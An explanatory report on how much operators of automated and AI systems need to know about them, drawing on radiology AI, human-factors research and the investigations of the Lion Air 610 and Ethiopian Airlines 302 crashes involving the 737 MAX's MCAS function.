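# Unknown and poorly understood automation: awareness and training for the people who operate automated and AI systems

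## What operators need to know about automation

Automation is a machine or program that does part of a task without a command for each action. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, an infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate, and hospital software sorts scans by urgency. AI systems are one kind of automation. Many use machine learning, in which developers fit the program's behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. Most older automation in aircraft and hospitals follows written rules.

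Here, an operator is anyone whose job includes noticing or correcting the failures of an automated system that affects their work, whether or not they chose to use it. This includes a pilot who switches on an autopilot and a radiologist who reads a scan that software has altered, even if nobody told the radiologist about the software.

Operators work from a mental model, which is what they believe about how a system works and what it will do next. No one's mental model is complete, and it rarely needs to be. The harm from a gap depends on which part of the model is missing, and five parts are worth distinguishing.

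- That the system exists. An operator who lacks this puts the automation's actions down to something else, such as a mechanical fault, the weather or a colleague.
- What it does. This includes its modes. A mode is a state in which the same input or event produces a particular behaviour, different from other states, so that one dial setting can mean an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another.
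- Which inputs it relies on. Woods (2025), a researcher on how people work with automation, applies to AI agents a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Fed a false reading, it does what would be right if the reading were true.
- How its failures look. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong, with its own cause and signs. One system can have several, and the signs of one may resemble those of an unrelated fault.
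- How to stop it. This matters most with a closed-loop system, which acts on its own readings without a person approving each action. It matters less with decision support, software that gives a clinician a score, alert or recommendation and leaves the action to the clinician.

These gaps are different from overtrust, which includes automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking other evidence. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses or disregards an AI tool's failure, and commission errors, where a person accepts the machine's decision despite evidence against it. Complacency is checking a system too little because one assumes it is working. It resembles the weak form of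 automation bias described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, in which users never consult contrary evidence within easy reach. In the paper's strong form, users know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

Much of the evidence for both comes from aviation. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, cites studies and incident reports in which pilots often failed to monitor important flight indicators or to disengage a malfunctioning autopilot. But operators can act on a warning against overreliance only if they know the automation exists.

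### Mongan and Kohli's five lessons

In March 2020, John Mongan and Marc Kohli, radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Life: Five Lessons for Radiology from the 737 MAX Disasters* in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed before the first crash.

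MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, although the trade press, including HealthExec and Diagnostic Imaging, presented the crashes as failures of AI. The comparison with radiology still holds, because the following lessons concern any automation that can act on bad data while the people around it are uninformed.

1. A malfunctioning system can do the opposite of what its designers intended. The worst case is therefore not simply the loss of the AI's help. Mongan gave the example of software that orders a radiologist's worklist. If the algorithm outputs high numbers for urgent cases and the worklist treats low numbers as urgent, the sickest patients go to the bottom.
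2. Connecting an algorithm to its inputs and outputs takes as much care as developing it. Hospitals should test the whole installation, and the system should cross-check its input against whatever other data are reasonably available.
3. People who work with an AI system need to know that it is there, and need training on its expected function and its anticipated dysfunction.
4. A closed-loop system should alert people clearly when it starts to act. They need a simple, fast way to disable it, and it should stay off long enough for them to deal with the failure.
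5. Regulation is necessary but may not be enough, particularly where a regulator delegates part of its review to the company under review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was at that time piloting a scheme called Pre-Cert, which shifted scrutiny from individual software products towards their developers. It ended the pilot in 2022.

The argument for telling and training everyone is that people who do not know AI is part of their workflow are less likely to catch its failures, which makes each failure riskier, as Mongan explained to Diagnostic Imaging. Even an accurate system can make a hospital less safe if the hospital does not tell staff about it, because people who would have caught its errors may miss them.

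His example was image reconstruction, the step in which a scanner's software turns raw measurements into a picture. Designers often intend AI reconstruction to be invisible to the radiologist reading the scan. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) at the FDA write that AI can make images look sharper, smoother and more detailed, and can speed up both scanning and reading. They also warn that it introduces new failure modes and can widen the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it holds. Grain and blur in a conventional image crudely signal that the underlying data are poor, so a radiologist who sees them reads more cautiously or asks for another scan. Software that smooths them away removes this warning. Radiologists need to know about the software to allow for this, or to ask for a conventional reconstruction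 of the same data.

"Everyone" also has to include operators other than the named user, such as the technologist who runs the scanner and the engineer who services it, even though neither uses the AI in the ordinary sense. The technologist sees hundreds of images a week and may notice a change in their texture before any radiologist does. The engineer may change a setting that the algorithm depends on.

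Teaching operators how a system fails is harder than teaching them how it works, because machine learning errors do not resemble human ones. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four North American professional societies, recommends that users learn the "distinctly non-human failure modes" of algorithms, the use the FDA cleared each tool for, and how biases in training data can reappear in a tool's output. Tools that generate text fail in other ways. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of practising nurses, proposes training on fabricated citations and on summaries that alter clinical meaning, though its survey data cannot show that such training makes use safer. Clinicians appear to want this kind of information. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants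 asked for a better understanding of how AI tools work and of their limits, so that they could detect errors.

In their commentary, Mongan and Kohli reasoned by analogy from two accidents. They did not measure whether informed staff catch more failures, but there is a simple mathematical reason to expect that such staff would.

### Why a missing explanation misleads

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once someone has observed a sign of it. For a cause C it reads:

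P(C | sign) = P(C) × P(sign | C) ÷ P(sign)

The prior probability, P(C), is how likely the cause was before the sign appeared. The likelihood, P(sign | C), is how often that cause produces the sign. P(sign) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every cause under consideration.

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, an alarming sign has three possible causes: two familiar faults, A and B, and a malfunction of the automation, C. Their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B each produce the sign with probability 0.1, and C produces it with probability 0.9. Multiplying each cause's prior by its probability of producing the sign gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.18, which sum to 0.26. An informed operator who sees the sign therefore gives C a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, and A a probability of 19%.

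An operator who has never heard of C considers only A and B, with priors of 0.625 and 0.375. Because A and B produce the sign equally often, seeing it doesn't change these probabilities, and the operator acts on A. If the informed operator's numbers are right, that action addresses the true cause about one time in five.

A third operator knows C exists but hasn't been trained on how it fails, and assumes it produces the sign no more often than A or B does.

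| What the operator knows (invented numbers) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C exists and often produces this sign | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| C exists, but not how its failure looks | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Nothing about C | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

The middle row supports training operators to recognize when a system is malfunctioning, as well as telling them it exists. Operators who know only that the system exists can consider it as a possible cause of a problem, but they need to know the signs of a malfunction to suspect it first.

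More evidence does not solve the problem for an operator who has never heard of C. Suppose the sign appears a second time, independently of the first. The informed operator's probability for C rises to 95%. The uninformed operator still gives A 62.5%, because C's prior of zero stays zero whatever the likelihood. The second appearance should cause this operator some unease, since their beliefs imply that two in a row happen only once in a hundred times. A careful person might start to suspect something unlisted, but that suspicion takes time to form and does not identify a switch to turn off.

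Real operators do not calculate like this. But the uninformed operator in the example reasons correctly and still reaches the wrong answer, so advice to think more carefully would not have helped.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Telling operators once is also not enough, because their knowledge fades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this happens to people who supervise automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, whose control systems did not use machine learning at the time. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

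Bainbridge's starting point was that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who must monitor the system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also decays, because people retrieve best what they use often, and people understand little of what they hear in a classroom without practical exercises. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

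Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice at work. Clinicians who use AI now face a similar problem, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) proposes scenario-based training and a minimum amount of unaided practice for them.

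### Automation surprises

Bainbridge drew on argument and other people's studies, while Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots directly. From the early 1990s they examined the flight management system, a rule-based computer that can steer the aircraft and manage its speed and altitude after pilots enter a route. They first collected pilots' accounts of difficulties and observed crews learning to fly automated aircraft. Then, in a simulator study published in 1994, they had experienced airline pilots fly a scenario with many events chosen to reveal what the pilots believed about the system.

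The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the scenario revealed gaps that routine flying had hidden and that could affect performance in an abnormal situation when time was short. Some pilots had incomplete mental models of how the modes worked and interacted. Some lost track of which mode was active, a failure of mode awareness. One cause is that the system can change mode without a direct command, for instance on reaching a target altitude. The result is an automation surprise, in which a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. In a later simulation on the more heavily automated Airbus A320, Sarter and Woods still found surprises, along with more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all.

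All these pilots knew the system existed and were licensed to fly with it. They operated it competently in normal conditions, so neither they nor their examiners had seen much sign of the gaps in their knowledge. Incident records may not reliably reveal such gaps either. MITRE, an American research organisation, points out in a review of automation accidents that it is difficult to report what one is not aware of.

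### The case for telling operators less

Under an opposing principle, operators should learn only what they can act on. Training time and memory are limited, and a manual that describes every function makes the few pages that matter in an emergency hard to find. The Bayes example can also support this principle. If causes A and C call for the same response, an operator who has never heard of C and blames A will still respond correctly. Designers can then teach one response to one recognisable sign, without teaching operators to diagnose the cause.

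There is evidence that too many functions and too much feedback do harm. MITRE reproduces a report in which a crew that missed an assigned altitude by 1,000 feet complained of "just too many different functions" controlling airspeed and descent. *How will artificial intelligence change medical training?* states that too much feedback from a system can confuse a pilot, while too little may deter the pilot from acting on a system error. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse more than they help. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea of irony to training and procedures, which can worsen the problem they were meant to solve.

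The principle depends, however, on a prediction that operators will recognise the sign amid whatever else is going wrong, and that the shared response will work. If the prediction is wrong, an operator who knows only that response will not know what else to do. Bainbridge observed that because written procedures cannot cover every possibility, employers train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. A shared response can also be right at first and wrong a minute later if an undisclosed closed-loop system starts acting again after the operator has corrected its effects.

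The principle allows more disclosure than it first appears to when it is applied item by item. Almost any operator can use the name of a system that may move the controls or alter the image, along with instructions for switching it off, and a manual can give both in a sentence or two. Few operators could act on a description of the system's code. People disagree mainly about how much to teach on inputs and signs of failure, because each addition takes up training time and its value depends on a failure that may never happen.

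## Lion Air 610 and the flight control function pilots were not told about

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 on the morning of 29 October 2018. It crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The case is unusually informative because a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely.

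Indonesia's transport safety committee, known as KNKT, led the investigation. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) covers both flights, the aircraft's design and the airline's maintenance.

### How MCAS worked

The stabilizer is the horizontal surface at the tail of an aircraft. On the 737 it pivots, and its position determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel. In a well-trimmed aircraft, the pilot can hold the nose steady without pushing or pulling on the control column. If the stabilizer is too far towards nose-down, the pilot has to pull, and has to pull harder the further it moves in that direction.

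The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in September 2019, Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their redesigned housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules did not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which countered the nose-up pitch by trimming the nose down.

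MCAS worked as follows:

1. It could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing.
2. It acted when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had one sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, each of which read the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and the two took turns. MCAS therefore relied on one sensor at a time and never compared it with the other.
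3. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, out of a total range of about 17 degrees. At the rate that KNKT gives, 0.81 degrees in three seconds, the full movement took a little over nine seconds.
4. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches, and this also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS acted again.

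Boeing designed the reset on the assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to balance, so each new activation would start from a safe position. But with a sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS kept activating after each reset, and whenever a pilot reversed only part of its trim, the next activation started with the aircraft trimmed further nose-down.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction to a falling nose, then no longer stopped the stabilizer. The crew could still stop it with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, but these disconnected the trim motor from the pilots' own switches as well as from MCAS, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by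 hand.

### How Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals

MCAS had a commercial purpose as well as an aerodynamic one. KNKT states that Boeing needed it to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch without simulator training. Airlines could then give them differences training, which covers only what is new in another version of a familiar aircraft. Boeing aimed for what the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer. Avoiding simulator sessions saves airlines money and keeps their pilots available to fly.

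The main account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. It is harsh and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", so readers may want to separate its verdicts from the records it draws on.

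The House Committee describes a plan within Boeing to downplay MCAS. Boeing staff reasoned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they described it as an addition to the speed trim system, which the NG already had. This was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of that system's software. Boeing also rejected a cockpit light to show when MCAS was operating.

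In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and from training. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, where airline pilots would never encounter it. The FAA group that set pilot training agreed. It knew the original version of MCAS, which was designed for extreme manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. That same month, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. The training group did not know about the expansion, although FAA flight-test staff did.

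Even for the original version of MCAS, Boeing's argument for not telling pilots about it considered only what the function did when it worked. Airline pilots would rarely reach a truly dangerous angle of attack, but a sensor can fail on any flight. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a false reading was enough to start MCAS in an ordinary climb. How often operators will encounter a function working as intended is a separate question from how often they will encounter it failing.

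When Indonesian officials visited Boeing in April 2017 to validate the aircraft's certificate, the briefing covered MCAS, among other topics. However, KNKT found no information about MCAS in the flight crew manuals or training.

Lion Air's pilots also lacked an alert they had reason to expect. On the NG, an "AOA DISAGREE" message appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing intended every MAX to show it too, but the delivered software did so only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. A pilot trained on earlier 737s could reasonably take the missing message to mean that the sensors agreed.

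### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

A hazard assessment is the step in aircraft certification that ranks each failure by severity, partly on assumptions about how pilots will respond. Boeing assessed MCAS in a flight simulator in late 2012. The NTSB lists four of the assumptions it used, here in plainer words:

1. Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can overcome it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
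2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots will act immediately to reduce any heavy force on the controls, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, it rated unwanted MCAS activation "major", the second-lowest of four categories (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). A major failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload, but the crew can be expected to cope.

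The rating also affected how thoroughly Boeing had to analyse a failure. KNKT explains that only failures rated hazardous or catastrophic required two more rigorous analyses. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other starts from a bad outcome and identifies the combinations of faults that could cause it. Either might have drawn attention to the reliance on a single sensor. The NTSB notes that severity ratings also guide procedures and training. An optimistic assumption about pilots could therefore lower the rating and so reduce the pressure to give them the information that would have made the assumption more realistic.

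Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal this problem because they reproduced only the stabilizer movement, with no other fault. Engineers moved the stabilizer directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop, all of which pointed to a trim fault.

A false angle-of-attack reading has many more effects than this, because the computers also use the reading to correct airspeed and altitude and to warn of a stall. In the real failure, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff. Alerts then told the crew that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. MCAS activated only later, when the flaps came up. By then the crew had several other emergencies to consider, each with its own checklist.

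The tests showed that pilots could overcome an obvious trim fault once it was presented to them. Because the tests left out other alarms, they could not measure whether pilots would pick out the fault among them, as Boeing assumed. In terms of the earlier Bayes' rule example, Boeing had tested its pilots on a sign that only one cause could produce. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

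Boeing also did not simulate repeated activation. Its engineers and test pilots discussed it and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each one. It is unclear whether anyone tested the expanded 2.5-degree movement in a simulator, because KNKT contradicts itself. In one passage, KNKT gives Boeing's account that pilots evaluated the movement at low speed and rated it minor. In another, it says Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree limit.

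Boeing had some evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. The House Committee describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA guidance that Boeing followed allowed it to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds.

The flight recorder later showed that the captain of flight 610 was slower to use the trim switches than Boeing's rating had assumed. When MCAS first activated, he responded to the force he felt by pulling the column back in less than two seconds, which would have stopped the stabilizer on an earlier 737. On this aircraft, the stabilizer kept moving for 10 seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to trim.

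The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. They included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that may accompany a failure, developing tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and designing systems that show crews which action comes first. Congress changed the certification law in 2020.

### The flight of 28 October

The aircraft's problems began on 26 October, when warning flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display during a flight from China to Indonesia. The flags kept returning, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a US repair company, had miscalibrated it, and the FAA later revoked the company's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

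That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until landing about 96 minutes later. The engineer had told the captain about the earlier faults and the new sensor. The captain had mentioned the sensor in his briefing, but he believed the problem had been fixed. He handed control to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument, and found that his own display was wrong.

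An off-duty pilot, a first officer qualified on the MAX, was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. While the captain was looking down to get the checklist, the off-duty pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to retrim. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after each of the first officer's trim inputs. After this happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

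The captain decided the problem was a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the trim motor runs without a command, and used the cutout switches to turn the motor off. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trimming returned almost at once. He turned the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

According to KNKT, the third pilot noticed the dive and the captain diagnosed the problem. The third pilot still helped a lot, because with one pilot flying and the other reading a checklist, nobody else was free to watch the aircraft's path. Later in the flight, the captain asked him to monitor the path, listen to the radio and check that the crew had not skipped any checklist items.

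The third pilot asked whether they should return to Denpasar, but the captain chose to continue to Jakarta, partly because none of the three checklists he used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called the decision to continue highly unusual. Boeing had records of 30 flights across its models with a stick shaker warning between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

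In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the airspeed disagreement, the altitude disagreement and a warning light for the system that sets how heavy the column feels. He left out the following:

- The stick shaker, which he believed was a result of the faults he had listed.
- The uncommanded movement of the stabilizer.
- His use of the cutout switches and the long stretch of manual trimming.

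The crew had also returned the switches to their normal position after landing, so the next people to enter the cockpit saw no sign of what had happened.

KNKT found that the entry broke the rules on reporting defects. It also attributed the omissions to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the failures and their effects were related. His safety report to the airline supports this. He wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and suggested a difference in airspeed as the reason. That system was the closest thing to MCAS in his manuals. He had stopped the fault without learning what it was, and he could not report a link between the stabilizer and the angle-of-attack sensor if he did not know of one.

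The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log. He flushed the left-hand air pressure units that supply the airspeed and altitude readings, ran a test and released the aircraft. He also skipped a required leak test, though it would not have found the fault. The troubleshooting steps for airspeed and altitude disagreements did not include checking the angle-of-attack sensor's values. That check was part of the steps for an "AOA DISAGREE" message, which this aircraft could not display.

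The airline's safety department did not acknowledge the captain's safety report until about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. The captain had also sent the text of the report to the duty manager for pilots, who thought the event was a routine fault.

### The flight of 29 October

The crew of flight 610 started with less information. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's faults before takeoff. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed. The captain was flying and asked the first officer to carry out the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the opening steps that pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not do them, and took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and start reading it.

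That checklist was a reasonable choice given the alerts, but it was unlikely to help. One step required the pilots to compare airspeeds with a table once the aircraft was trimmed and stable, but MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. The checklist's threshold for an unreliable reading was an error of more than 20 knots, but the two pilots' displays differed by only about 15.

When the crew first raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew then extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes because it worked only with the flaps up. Nothing in the recordings suggests that the pilots knew why. They then raised the flaps a second time without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. One sentence in a manual could have explained that extending the flaps stopped MCAS, and pilots who knew this would have had a strong reason to leave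 them extended and return to land.

Over the next five minutes, the captain countered each activation and roughly held his altitude. He then asked the first officer to take control, without mentioning that he had been repeatedly trimming the nose up. The recording ended just over a minute later.

According to KNKT's timeline, the stabilizer stood at 5.4 units when the first officer took over. Each unit is one degree, and zero is full nose-down.

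| MCAS began to act (local time) | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Stabilizer afterwards | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Stabilizer afterwards | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | 3.5 | not given |
| 6:31:15 | about 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in total | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | not given | 93 lb |

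The first officer was pulling hard, but he was not trimming for long enough. His pull eventually reached 103 lb, while the certification standard allows at most 75 lb, and only with two hands and for a short time. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK.

### Whether existing procedures and better airmanship would have been enough

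The case for relying on the crew starts with a remedy that already existed. The runaway stabilizer procedure cuts power to the trim motor, which stops MCAS as it stops any other electrical trim fault. Pilots learned it by heart on the NG as a single response to one recognisable sign. The crew of flight 043 used it successfully without having heard of MCAS. The captain of flight 610 also controlled the aircraft for several minutes with the ordinary trim switches. If he had trimmed it back to balance and then used the cutout switches, he would have ended the emergency.

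KNKT's findings about the crew support this reading, because they describe problems that a longer manual would not have corrected. According to his training records, the first officer had failed to identify a checklist in 2014 and had trouble controlling the aircraft in manual flight in 2016, and he showed the same weaknesses on flight 610. An assessor had written in 2017 that the captain's teamwork needed to improve. On flight 610 the captain did not divide the tasks clearly, check that the first officer had done the memory items, or describe the state of the aircraft when he handed control to him. Neither pilot declared an emergency, so the controller continued to treat the flight as normal and told it to change heading eight times.

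Maintenance also failed. The engineer in Denpasar did not record the values from the test that follows a sensor installation, and the photographs he later gave investigators as proof of a satisfactory result showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB deliberately installed a misaligned sensor, the same test detected it. Lion Air counted a fault as repetitive after two occurrences in 30 days, but its maintenance contractor required three. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported that the airline should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

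The opposing reading is that pilots could not easily tell that the runaway stabilizer procedure applied. Boeing expected them to identify a runaway from *continuous* nose-down trimming, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then started again after five seconds. A moving trim wheel was not alarming in itself, because the speed trim system often moves it during a normal climb. KNKT added that MAX training did not revisit the runaway procedure, and that nothing in the cockpit connected the stabilizer's movement to it. It concluded that Boeing should not have relied on pilots to make the connection from memory. The crew had not been told about MCAS or its effects, and no procedure covered a false angle-of-attack reading. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) quotes KNKT as calling Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses "incorrect".

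Flight 043 is weaker evidence for the airmanship case than it first appears. Its captain knew about the new sensor, had a first officer with reliable instruments, and had a third pilot watching the aircraft. Even so, MCAS activated three times before he diagnosed the problem, and he later turned the motor back on. The flight proves that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing about it, but not that an ordinary crew of two would do so reliably, and certification depends on reliability. The NTSB compared both Lion Air flights with the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The pilots responded differently on each flight, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

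The two readings conflict less than they appeared to in the public argument about blame. Differences in skill, preparation and the number of pilots in the cockpit help explain why one crew survived and the other did not, while the design and the missing information explain why survival depended on those differences. The first officer's weaknesses were on record, but he held a valid licence and his airline had passed him as fit to fly, so the aircraft had to be safe for him to fly. KPBS (2019) summarised the Indonesian report as naming the design flaw the "primary cause" and the other failures contributing factors. KNKT itself presents its conclusions as findings and contributing factors, and warns readers against using its reports to assign blame.

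Nobody can know whether a page on MCAS would have saved flight 610. The first officer struggled to find a checklist listed on the cover of the handbook, and he might not have recalled a paragraph about a rare function. The case for disclosure is stronger for the evening before, when there was no time pressure. If the captain that evening had known that MCAS moved the stabilizer and relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, he would have had good reason to suspect the sensor that an engineer had replaced that day. He could have written this in the log, and an engineer who also knew about MCAS could have checked the sensor overnight. Informing operators therefore helps outside emergencies too, because they supply the information that others use to find and repair a fault.

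After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS as well as updating the manuals and training. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can overcome with the column. A crew that fails to recognise an MCAS fault should therefore still be able to keep the aircraft under control.

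## Ethiopian Airlines 302 and what pilots were told after the first crash

Boeing began work on new MCAS software soon after the Lion Air crash, and in the meantime Boeing and the FAA relied on written notices to pilots. The software was still not ready four months later, on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a 737 MAX 8 bound for Nairobi, crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The airline had already received a description of the fault and the steps for stopping it. The pilots used the cutout switches, as the notices advised, but still could not keep the aircraft under control.

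### The notices of November 2018

Boeing issued a bulletin for the MAX's flight crew operations manual on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an article in an online aviation safety library, reproduces the main passage. Boeing warned that false angle-of-attack data could make "the pitch trim system" push the nose down in steps of up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but the movement might start again five seconds after they let go, and would keep returning until they moved both cutout switches, as the existing runaway stabilizer checklist instructed.

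The FAA followed on 7 November with an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that required airlines to add similar instructions to the flight manual. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing did in a separate message to airlines on 10 November.

The missing name mattered less than it had before the first crash, because pilots now had a description of the failure, the sensor behind it and a way to stop it. They did not learn from the bulletin that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so they had no reason to think of extending the flaps. Two other passages in the bulletin were confusing, according to the Ethiopian investigators' analysis, which AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces at length:

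- Boeing described "an AOA failure condition" that occurs "during manual flight only". AOA stands for angle of attack. A sensor can fail at any time, and only the MCAS response depends on the autopilot being off. A pilot could read the sentence as meaning that the whole problem would disappear once the autopilot was on.
- A note gave pilots the option of using electric trim to bring the aircraft back to balance *before* moving the cutout switches. In the runaway stabilizer checklist, and in the training for it, pilots moved the switches first and then trimmed by hand.

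Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* explains that regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, told airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to pilots through Logipad, an electronic document system. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, took part in the investigation and later objected that the airline had used only Logipad to pass them on, and that the system gave the airline no assurance that crews had read and understood them.

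The training records in the official account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), show that the pilots had little practice to back up the notices. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. He had taken the computer-based differences training in July 2018, and his last simulator check was on 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer was 25 and had 361 flying hours in total. He had a simulator check on 3 December, after the notices, but the airline recorded it under the older 737-700/800.

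Complying with the directive for this aircraft meant revising a manual. The maintenance records date the revision to 8 November, a week before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The airline also sent Boeing questions after the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian investigators believed that an answer to one of them could have given pilots better guidance, but Boeing declined to give an explanation.

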